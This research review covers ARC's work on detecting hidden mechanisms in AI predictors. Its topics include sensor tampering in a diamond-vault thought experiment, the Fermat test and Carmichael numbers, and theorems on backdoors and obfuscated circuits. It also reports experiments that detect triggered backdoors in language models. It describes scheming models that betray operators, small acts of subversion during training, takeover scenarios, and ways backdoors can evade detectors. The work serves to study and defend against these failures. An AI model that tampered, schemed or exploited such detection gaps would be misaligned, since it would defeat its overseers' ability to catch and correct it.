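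The repair needs an explanation that accounts for the camera reading "good" and for the plate reading "good", each on its own, but not for both reading "good" together. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd, since any person would draw the conclusion at once. Xu hoped that a theory of explanations would not require this step, so that an explanation could leave out the connection between the two readings as a separate mechanism. ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation such as cumulant propagation, but it had mostly put the repair aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

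### Goals that nobody has reached before

In the comments on the post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want something to happen for an unusual reason. Someone who wants a new cure for cancer can't check that a drug works for the normal reason, because no earlier drug has worked. Vaniver conceded that the method might still succeed here, since there is a normal reason why a patient seems healthy. But Vaniver doubted that this would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

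Christiano's answer was that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. The two-sensor repair is meant to handle this, though he was less confident in it than in the general direction of research. He also thought the simpler case, without new situations, was hard and useful enough to solve first. If the whole approach failed, he expected it would be because nobody could define explanations or find them.

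The reply works for the drug because doctors have examined many healthy patients, so the trusted data can link good readings to good health. Nobody has a trusted example of a working Dyson sphere. The owner could perhaps check its parts, such as whether the power meters respond to real power, but Christiano did not discuss that case.

### Deception that was there during training

Vikrant Varma offered a different kind of counterexample. Suppose that during training a model reasons about deceiving its operators, perhaps because it has read ARC's post. This reasoning influences its training outputs and becomes part of the normal explanation for them, so nothing would look abnormal when the model finally deceives someone.

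Christiano replied with a version in which the model decides whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and in training always decides to tell the truth. A good explanation of the training behavior has to include this decision. But since the decision never varied, a sub-explanation can replace it with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the variation in the outputs. On a new input, the model decides to lie and forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault. The sub-explanation doesn't account for that forecast, so the procedure flags it. The model uses the same parts as before, but for a different reason.

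Flagging the lie may not be enough. ARC's plan was to shut the system down and retrain it on the case where it lied. But in some high-stakes settings, according to the 2022 post, a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case.

Varma also imagined a model whose understanding of the world includes an alien notion of object permanence, which humans would reject and a robber could exploit. Christiano asked what this notion would be and how a network would implement it. He thought attempts to describe such a case in detail might always fail because the procedure works, but said nobody could settle this without a satisfactory theory of heuristic arguments.

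### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who objected to its plans for finding explanations, turned to anomaly detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He was most worried that nobody had any idea what the algorithm would look like. His more specific objections assumed that ARC would somehow find one.

Matolcsi started with safe distillation, an easier task that ARC used as a stepping stone. It involves a trusted model that is slow because it reasons at length, and a faster, smarter model that can solve the same problems but may be scheming. The detector has to flag when the fast model does something the trusted model would not do, without running the trusted model. This makes an anomaly well defined, but Matolcsi didn't see how the trusted model would help to find one. In his extreme example, the trusted model plays chess by searching every possible continuation,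 which takes exponential time, and the fast model is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move. Explaining why would require matching the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search, and he couldn't imagine how to do that. He was nearly as pessimistic about realistic cases, in which the trusted model might write out long chains of reasoning, search the web or consult people.

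Matolcsi's objection about new situations involves a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The vault's AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. He found it hard to believe that any boundary would class this event as normal and tampering as abnormal. His colleagues accepted that such events would cause false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms much more often, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, but he wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything without an algorithm to argue about.

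By then ARC had another proposal for telling real outcomes from tampered sensors, which Matolcsi saw as a descendant of the camera and pressure plate. Half-finished tampering makes the sensors contradict each other. If a plan tampers with two cameras and we delete the step for one of them, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If we delete half the steps of an honest plan, the thief may succeed, but then both cameras will show an empty pedestal. So the detector could use the predictor to forecast the results of many partial versions of a plan, and flag the plan if any version leads to contradictory readings.

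Matolcsi called this clever and thought that experiments of this sort were promising, but he had four doubts:

- Nobody had worked out how to delete parts of a plan in a principled way, or why heuristic arguments would be especially good for it.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion. He thought an efficient search could probably deal with this.
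- The AI system could hire people to tamper, or build another AI system to do it. Deleting the step in which it hires them leaves no tampering at all, so no contradiction appears.
- The robber might be tampering too. If the vault's AI system protects both the diamond and the cameras, deleting half of its work leaves some cameras for the robber to alter. The readings then contradict each other, and the detector flags an honest plan.

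ARC acknowledged the problem of the tampering robber but had no solution. For the hired helpers, it hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, since the explanation would have separate steps for what the helpers do to each camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defense relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether the predicted readings would stay consistent if such a fact were deleted. He said he might be misunderstanding the proposal.

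Matolcsi's last objection concerns scheming, and it conflicts with Christiano's reply to Varma. He argued that a schemer that turns on its operators may be acting for its usual reason, which is to do whatever helps it gain power in the long run. A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but would also bring back the false alarms.

Christiano's reply depends on a more detailed explanation, because a desire for power doesn't account for honest answers by itself. The explanation also has to include something like the model's judgment that it can't yet get away with betrayal. If that judgment was constant in training, a sub-explanation can hold it fixed and detect when it changes. Matolcsi's further point is harder to answer this way. A scheming model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case its judgment was never constant.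 If these acts make up 2 percent of the behavior and ε is 1 percent, no plausibly good sub-explanation can omit the mechanism behind them.

### What ARC has said since

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not published a point-by-point answer to these objections. Its *Mike's-Eye View* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the program. The author writes that anomaly detection would cure both deception and reward hacking (getting a high training score in ways that the trainers did not intend). But he can't begin to describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The procedure also assumes that a detector can tell the mechanisms apart efficiently, which is the subject of ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Other researchers have begun to test simpler detectors on real networks.

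In a footnote to *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he still thinks explanations will make it possible to train a model on the causes of good observations. ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

In the comments there, he described using explanations to predict outcomes rather than to identify mechanisms. For example, an estimator could give the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, because the explanation has to include whatever makes a takeover likely, even though it would never contain the words "trying to take over". Similarly, an estimator that captured how a chess network works should give it a lower chance of winning in games where the network has decided not to play well.

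This would avoid some of Matolcsi's problems. The estimator would not need to match the chess network to an exhaustive search. The nanobot defense would not set off an alarm just for being new, since an investigation would find the diamond in its place. Christiano agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI system builds another to do its job, people will be unsure whether the new system is safe, and he did not claim that ARC's methods could guarantee its safety.

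The remaining gap is a takeover so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. One could instead ask what an investigation would find if people first shut down every AI system and then looked at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thought that answering questions of this kind would solve most of the problem, but he called the approach "far from bulletproof". He wrote that researchers would at some point have to do the philosophical work needed to refer to the causes of what people observe.

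## Can two mechanisms behind one output be told apart?

Christiano's procedure for flagging tampering assumes that a program can identify which mechanism is behind a particular forecast. The explanation criterion requires this too. Even if every good enough explanation of the vault predictor's forecasts mentions tampering, the owner still has to find out, in a practical amount of time, whether today's forecast of a safe diamond is due to tampering or to the diamond actually being safe.

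In a comment under the Alignment Research Center post of November 2022, Christiano conjectured that whenever a circuit can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm can take an input and work out which mechanism was responsible. This was true in every case he knew of. "Efficient" here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The algorithm may use random numbers and make an occasional mistake.

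ARC based its main plan on this conjecture, although Christiano saw only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He was doubtful because a claim about every possible circuit has consequences for number theory and physics as well as for neural networks. He knew of no counterexample, but he considered this weak evidence because nobody could yet say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct.

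### Gliders and vanishing determinants

The simplest case is a circuit that computes "A or B". If it outputs 1, we can run the A part and the B part separately and see which of them was true.

Another case uses the game of life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps in empty space. In Christiano's example, the input fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells in the middle of a much larger grid. The circuit simulates a million steps and outputs 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is ever alive. When it outputs 1, the cause is usually a glider reaching the edge, and much more rarely something else, such as a larger moving pattern called a medium-weight spaceship. Anyone who looks at the grid during the simulation can tell which.

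ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows how an explanation could be used to do this sorting without a person looking. Two sensors, A and B, are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent. A model that simulates the grid reproduces this pattern, and a heuristic argument partly explains it. The five cells of a glider have about a 0.004 percent probability of appearing by chance, the cells in its path are probably empty, and the rules then carry it from A to B. This estimate is forty times the rate for unrelated sensors but less than half the true rate.

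A program classifies a new case by checking whether both events in the explanation occurred, meaning that the five cells appeared and nothing was in the way. The check fails if one glider passed A and a different glider passed B. It also fails if a glider passed A and hit debris, and the collision happened to create another glider heading for B.

The check is easy because each step of the explanation refers to cells that are either alive or dead on a given run. An explanation of a trained network may instead consist of averages and covariances over many inputs, and it is unclear what it means for a covariance to hold on one input. ARC thought cumulant propagation could give this a meaning, but did not know whether other kinds of heuristic argument could.

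Christiano's third case is a determinant that comes out as 0. The determinant of a square table of numbers adds and subtracts all the products that take one entry from each row and column. When most entries are 0, every product may contain a 0, which makes the determinant 0 whatever the other entries are. For example, the table with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0) has determinant 0 because its second column is all 0s. Much more rarely, several products are not 0 but cancel by coincidence, as in the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), whose determinant is 1 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 0.

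We can distinguish them by replacing the nonzero entries with new random numbers and recalculating the determinant. The first table might become (5, 2) and (3, 4), with determinant 14, while the second still gives 0. This takes one extra calculation and doesn't require finding the products that canceled.

### A composite number that passes for a prime

The case that worried Christiano most comes from testing whether a number is prime. The Fermat test checks a number n by raising a random smaller number a to the nth power and dividing by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and almost every composite number (a product of smaller numbers) fails for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a.

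Carmichael's first example, as *Ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013) recounts, was 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a fact about primes. If p is a prime that does not divide a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For the three factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and each of these divides 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by any of the primes 3, 11 and 17 that does not divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by that prime. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561. This holds for every a, so repeating the test with new random numbers will never show that 561 is not prime. *Carmichael Numbers* proves that no product of two different primes has this property, so at least three primes are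 needed.

The Rabin-Miller test exposes 561 by looking at the steps on the way to the final remainder. If n is prime and a number squared leaves remainder 1, the number itself must leave remainder 1 or n − 1. Take a = 2. On division by 561:

- 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, as it would for a prime.
- 2²⁸⁰, whose square is 2⁵⁶⁰, leaves remainder 1, which a prime also allows.
- 2¹⁴⁰, whose square is 2²⁸⁰, leaves remainder 67.

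Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 that is neither 1 nor 560. A prime has no such root, so 561 is composite. The root also gives the factors. The product 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, while 68 shares the factor 17. 561 passes this test for only 10 of the 560 possible choices of a, so a few random tries almost always show that it is composite.

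Primes and Carmichael numbers can therefore be told apart, so they don't refute the conjecture. But the Fermat test was in use for many years before anyone found a test like Rabin-Miller in the 1970s, and Christiano used that period as a model of what could go wrong in the vault. Passing the test corresponds to sensors showing a happy person, a prime corresponds to a person who really is happy, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. If the predictor's calculation is like the Fermat test, it predicts good readings in both cases and contains nothing that distinguishes them.

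Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search would hardly ever find one, but an extra requirement can change that. If the search is for a multiple of 3 that is larger than 3 and passes the Fermat test, no prime qualifies, so it can only return a composite number such as 561. A search for plans that achieve something very hard could end in tampering for the same reason.

One reader objected that this is a lack of ability rather than a problem of hidden knowledge, because an AI system that can't recognize a kind of tampering can hardly do it on purpose. Christiano answered that the system doesn't need to recognize the tampering, because it can try random plans until its predictor forecasts good readings and then carry out that plan.

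The explanation criterion has an odd consequence for the Fermat test. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides it twice and, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself, and 561 meets it through the three divisions above. So one explanation covers all the passes without mentioning whether n is prime. If that explanation is good enough, then by this criterion the test doesn't know whether n is prime, even though nearly every number that passes is prime. Christiano made a similar suggestion, that primes and Carmichael numbers might turn out not to be distinct mechanisms.

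He was wary of taking comfort from the verdict that a predictor of this kind doesn't know whether the sensors show real people, and couldn't answer honestly even if it were trying to. People would still lose control to a capable system that tampered without knowing it. He thought that while "knowledge" remained so vague, calling this something other than an alignment failure would only hide failures in the parts nobody understands.

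### A distinguisher that exists but is hard to find

The conjecture claims that an efficient distinguisher exists, not that anyone can find it. Christiano's last case is a circuit for "A or B", scrambled so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can pick out the A and B parts. A distinguisher still exists, because someone who knows how to undo the scrambling can recover the two parts and check each. Working out how to undo it from the scrambled circuit alone may be infeasible.

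He therefore also wanted a stronger claim, that the distinguisher takes at most about as many bits to specify as the circuit. The scrambled "A or B" satisfies this, because the circuit must contain the secret key used in the scrambling and so takes more bits than the distinguisher. The claim matters for training because if gradient descent can find a scrambled network, including its key, it should also be able to find a distinguisher that is no harder to specify.

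Prime numbers are a harder case for this stronger claim. Christiano saw no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a better one. The better tests are somewhat more complex, so gradient descent might learn the Fermat test and never find them. He hoped for a recipe that would need fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test has, for example by pointing to certain parts of the test and making them random. He called this a tall order, because the recipe would have to produce, without using any facts about numbers, something mathematicians did not have until the 1970s.

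If distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable in practice, anomaly detection fails, and so do most other approaches to ELK. A loss that rewards honest answers doesn't help if no efficient algorithm can produce them. Interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, can help when training doesn't reward telling the mechanisms apart, but it can't find an efficient way to do so if none exists.

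Christiano discussed several fallbacks. The owner could make the sensors so robust that defeating them is harder than protecting the diamond, although he found it frightening to rely on the most capable systems being physically unable to do something they would otherwise do. Alternatively, the owner could make the sensors robust enough that nobody defeats them by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes plans.

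The remaining fallback is closest to the explanation criterion. The plan is to define knowledge formally, design algorithms that catch any tampering the AI system knows about, and then check that the system understands its situation well enough to know about tampering. Christiano thought a predictor with a detailed mechanical picture of people and cameras might be unable to confuse them the way the Fermat test confuses numbers. He gave no definition and called the idea a vague catch-all.

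### What ARC proved about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. It gives a clean version of the question, since the model has an ordinary mechanism and a planted one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned it into a game between an attacker and a defender:

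1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that outputs 0 or 1, from some agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

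The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, or even see it before choosing f, the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which one has the backdoor.

With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on how varied the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender can win with probability close to 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the given function's outputs and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses all the places where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

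This defense takes exponential time. For defenders with realistic computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved that every class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. In a setting where programs can consult a random function, some classes are efficient to defend but not to learn.

Their negative result concerns the class of all circuits of reasonable size. It assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse) and that programs can scramble circuits so that two circuits with the same behavior become indistinguishable. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when f and f* differ on a single input. The attacker starts from a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random, and makes a backdoored circuit that is also scrambled but gives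 the opposite answer at the trigger. An efficient defender who sees the backdoored circuit and the trigger can't tell that the answer is wrong.

This theorem is compatible with Christiano's conjecture, because each backdoored circuit has a very short distinguisher, which checks whether the input equals the trigger. The theorem shows that no single efficient program can recover the right check from every scrambled circuit, so a reader of the finished weights can't always tell mechanisms apart. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but Christiano and colleagues thought it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense. People also have access to the whole training process, and in the construction, a defender with the key behind the original circuit could easily detect the trigger.

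Decision trees give a more hopeful result. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the trees are not too large, the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

As a rough example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f* differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth j in f and at depth k in f*. Any input that agrees with the trigger on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the functions differ there too. At least one input in 2^(j+k) does so, and j + k must therefore be at least 60. Only one input in 2²¹ reaches any given leaf at depth 21, so at most about 0.05 percent of inputs reach leaves of f deeper than 20. The random trigger almost certainly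 lands at depth 20 or less in f, and must then land at depth 40 or more in f*. Rejecting every input that reaches a leaf deeper than 30 catches the backdoor and raises a false alarm on fewer than one ordinary input in a million.

The defender here uses how the tree reaches its answer, which ARC calls a mechanistic defense. An obvious extension to formulas made of AND and OR gates would check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With three bits, f is "x₂ and x₃", and f* is "(x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)) and x₂". They differ only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. Read's formula continues the pattern to any number of bits. With 31 bits, f* differs from f on about one input in two billion. Yet every gate in f* receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate looks unusual.

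Rewriting the longer formula in the equivalent form "the first 30 bits are all 1, or the last two bits are both 1" makes the backdoor visible. The first condition is true for only about one input in a billion, including the trigger. So whether the defender can see the second mechanism depends on how the formula is written. A description of what each gate usually receives would leave out the rare condition.

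Christiano and his coauthors studied backdoors as an analogy for a system that cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when it doesn't. The analogy is imperfect because the learning-based defenses may depend on the trigger being drawn at random, and such a system's trigger is not. The researchers hoped that a mechanistic defense would carry over better, but knew of few examples.

### Detectors on real networks

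Researchers don't have ready examples of networks that tamper with sensors, so they plant a second mechanism in a network and test whether a detector can detect it. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Roger and colleagues' 2023 measurement-tampering benchmark is the closest experiment to the vault. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of its datasets, but none reached the best possible performance.

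The research group EleutherAI built its "quirky" language models the same year. In the arithmetic version, the model reads a statement such as "12 + 14 = 26" and the name of a character, and answers "True" or "False". Alice adds correctly, while Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Both reject 12 + 14 = 27, so the output is the same under two different rules. A detector is given only trusted examples with Alice and has to flag the ones with Bob.

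Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of detectors on quirky models. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The vault's owner has no labeled examples of the tampering that matters, so he can't tell in advance which detector to trust.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) introduces a detector that checks whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs. Most earlier detectors instead flag an input whose activations are far from those of trusted inputs. The new detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each copy's loss on the trusted inputs and the new one. The new input has no known right answer, so the detector uses the original model's answer in its place. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses tend to rise and fall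 together from copy to copy. The detector treats a new input as suspicious if its losses don't follow those of the trusted inputs.

They argue that this works because a planted mechanism must not damage ordinary performance, so it tends to use combinations of weights that ordinary performance barely depends on. Changing those combinations affects the planted behavior but not the trusted one. They concede that the separation is never complete in a real network.

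They first tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with a trigger added to 5 percent of the training images. The score rewards a drop in the attack's success and subtracts any drop in accuracy on normal images, so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. The best version that judges each image on its own averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defenses. With a trigger in only 0.1 percent of the training images, the gap shrank, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. These scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because each detector that judges images as they arrive was given the cutoff that maximized its score. An owner who didn't know which images were bad couldn't choose that cutoff.

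They also trained two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger was present. The trigger was usually a tag in the prompt. In a harder version, it was a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. All four baselines used activations. The table gives AUROC scores and the number of training examples the model had seen.

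| Model and trigger | Training examples | Lowest and highest baseline | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.46 to 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 16,384 | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.982 |

Training can make a network's internal activity look normal while the network does something abnormal. On a Gemma model trained this way, functional attribution scored 1.00, and the baselines scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

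The method also separated Bob's arithmetic from Alice's perfectly, with only Alice in the trusted set. For this result it used all the test cases together, which is easier than judging each as it arrives. The original quirky experiments also tested whether a detector that had seen only easy problems would work on hard ones. Keenan and colleagues did not test this, as their problems were equally difficult in both sets. The vault needs a detector that can make this jump from easy to hard cases, because its trusted inputs are the situations that people understand.

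Functional attribution is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the baselines, and 26 seconds on the larger Llama model. The researchers suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a faster detector. It also depends on clean trusted data. In one image experiment, the score of its most accurate version fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger, while images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The owner's ε also has to guard against unnoticed tampering in the trusted set.

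### What the detectors can show about the criterion

A high score shows that an efficient distinguisher exists for that network and that pair of mechanisms, which adds support to Christiano's conjecture. The support is mild because the experimenters chose the second mechanism themselves, so a program that searched the prompt for the tag would score 1 without looking at the model. These tests include no backdoor like the Carmichael numbers, for which nobody can write down the check beforehand.

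A high score also doesn't show what a model knows. A suspicious reading from functional attribution means that the answer relies on weights that the trusted answers don't. For Bob's sums, this shows that the model uses a second rule, but not that the rule raises the first digit by one or that the model treats the result as wrong. The explanation criterion requires an explanation that includes such facts. At most, the detector provides evidence that an explanation of the trusted behavior would be incomplete for the new input.

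A flag from the detector may not even mean that a new mechanism produced the output. Keenan and colleagues' method also flags pictures of house numbers given to a classifier trained to recognize animals and vehicles, and images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The house numbers are unusual inputs, but the network might be processing them badly with its ordinary machinery. A detector that can't separate a new situation from a new mechanism would flag the vault's legitimate but unfamiliar defenses, and measuring its AUROC on planted backdoors would not reveal this problem.

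Low scores are just as hard to interpret. On the biography trigger, one activation detector scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while functional attribution scored 0.98 on the same model. The two mechanisms could therefore be told apart, but the activation detector failed to do so. On Read's formula, any detector that checks one gate at a time must fail in this way. The failures that Johnston and colleagues found are thus evidence against the detectors they tried, but only weak evidence about whether good explanations of those models would include the second rule.

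If every efficient detector failed on some network, the criterion could still give either verdict. The network might be like the scrambled circuit, where a complete explanation mentions the trigger but nobody can find that explanation. Under the criterion, the network would then know about the trigger. Or it might be like the Fermat test, where one explanation covers both cases and the network doesn't know which one it is in. Because the detectors would give the same readings for both networks, only an explanation could distinguish them.

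## Facts a model holds that its outputs do not use

Nothing in the Fermat test distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers, so it seems fair to conclude that the test doesn't know which kind of number it has. But a network can contain a variable that distinguishes two cases and not use it to produce its output. Under the explanation criterion, this network doesn't know which case it has either.

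Suppose the vault's predictor has a neuron whose activation is always the temperature of the room, which the predictor works out from the heaters that a plan switches on. A probe can read the temperature almost perfectly. But every weight leading out of the neuron is 0, so setting the neuron to 0 or to 500 degrees doesn't change the forecast on any input. The best explanation of the forecasts therefore leaves the temperature out, and under the criterion the predictor doesn't know it, whichever behavior we choose to explain. The temperature is an idle fact, meaning that we can read it from the model's internals but it makes no difference to the behavior we want to explain.

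This verdict is fairly easy to accept, because the model's outputs don't use what the neuron records. Rejecting it because the fact can be calculated from the model's activations would also imply that the model knows every consequence of its input, including those only a physicist could work out.

Gradient descent would not build such a neuron, since changing the weights that lead into it doesn't affect the loss. But the neuron could be left over from an earlier stage of training, when the predictor still used the temperature.

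### A predictor that takes a shortcut

The definition implies that a model doesn't know a fact its outputs don't use, which is much harder to accept when the fact is about tampering. Suppose that in nearly every training recording, the camera's next frame looks like its last one. The predictor reaches a low loss by copying the last frame forward. It is wrong when a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone, but such recordings are rare. The predictor also computes a variable t because an earlier training task needed it. The variable is 1 if a plan tampers with the camera and 0 otherwise.

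Suppose that under one possible plan for the vault, a robber leaves with the diamond and the camera plays a recording of it. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and t is 1. The best explanation of this forecast is that the last frame showed a diamond and the predictor copies the last frame. Tampering doesn't appear in this explanation, so under the criterion the predictor doesn't know about it. The check for abnormal mechanisms also misses the tampering, because copying is the normal reason for the forecast. Yet a reporter with access to t could have warned the owner.

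Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that a predictor could not have forecast the video accurately without knowing about the tampering. The copying predictor is an exception. More carefully, they claimed that if the predictor forecasts a diamond because the robber will tamper with the camera, then the tampering has to show up somewhere in the probabilities it infers. Copying doesn't meet that condition. They acknowledged that a real model might rely on simple heuristics or correlations, but thought a realistic predictor would probably also use something like inference in a Bayes net.

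### How a fact can be idle

A variable can fail to affect an output in several ways, and the criterion doesn't treat them alike.

| Why the variable seems idle | Example in the vault | Effect of removing it | Verdict under the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads it | The temperature neuron | None on any input | The predictor doesn't know the fact, relative to any behavior |
| Only other inputs use it | t affects the forecast only when a plan cuts the power | None on the inputs under study | It doesn't know the fact relative to this behavior, but may relative to a wider one |
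| Another route does the same work | The predictor stores the shared variable v twice | None, unless we remove both copies | It knows the fact if both routes carry it |
| Its effect is small | t changes the forecast on one input in two hundred | A small change | It depends on the threshold for a good enough explanation |

A removal test can mislead when the predictor holds two copies of v. Suppose each of the ten sensor forecasts is "safe" if either copy is "safe". Setting one copy to "not safe" changes nothing, because the other is still "safe". Someone who tests one copy at a time would conclude that the forecasts use neither, though setting both to "not safe" would ruin the forecasts. Every good explanation has to mention at least one copy, so if both copies stand for the diamond's safety, every good explanation mentions the diamond's safety, and the predictor knows about it.

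### Removing what a probe can read

Before ARC posed the ELK problem, researchers were already separating information that a probe can read from information that a network uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's last layer of activations. They then deleted the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

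| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

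Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but deleting that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property hurt the predictions.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 percent before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random deletions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. So BERT's predictions did not use this information when the word was visible, and depended on it slightly when the word was hidden. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and in these tests the researchers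 applied it only to BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers might already have used the phrase boundaries.

### Right answers that a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge without requiring the model to use it. Each plausible correct answer to a question is paired with each plausible incorrect one, and the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the model's observable word probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on those probabilities.

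One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, "Volvo" about 1 percent and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of those pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

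The full study tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's score was on average 40 percent higher than the best observable score, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

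By this definition, Gemma knows who makes the bus, but under the explanation criterion it doesn't, at least relative to its answer "BMW", because the model doesn't use the information the probe detects to produce that answer. However, the probe reads activations from when the model's input contains both the question and a candidate answer. It therefore measures whether the model can recognize the right answer, not whether the model represents that answer while writing "BMW".

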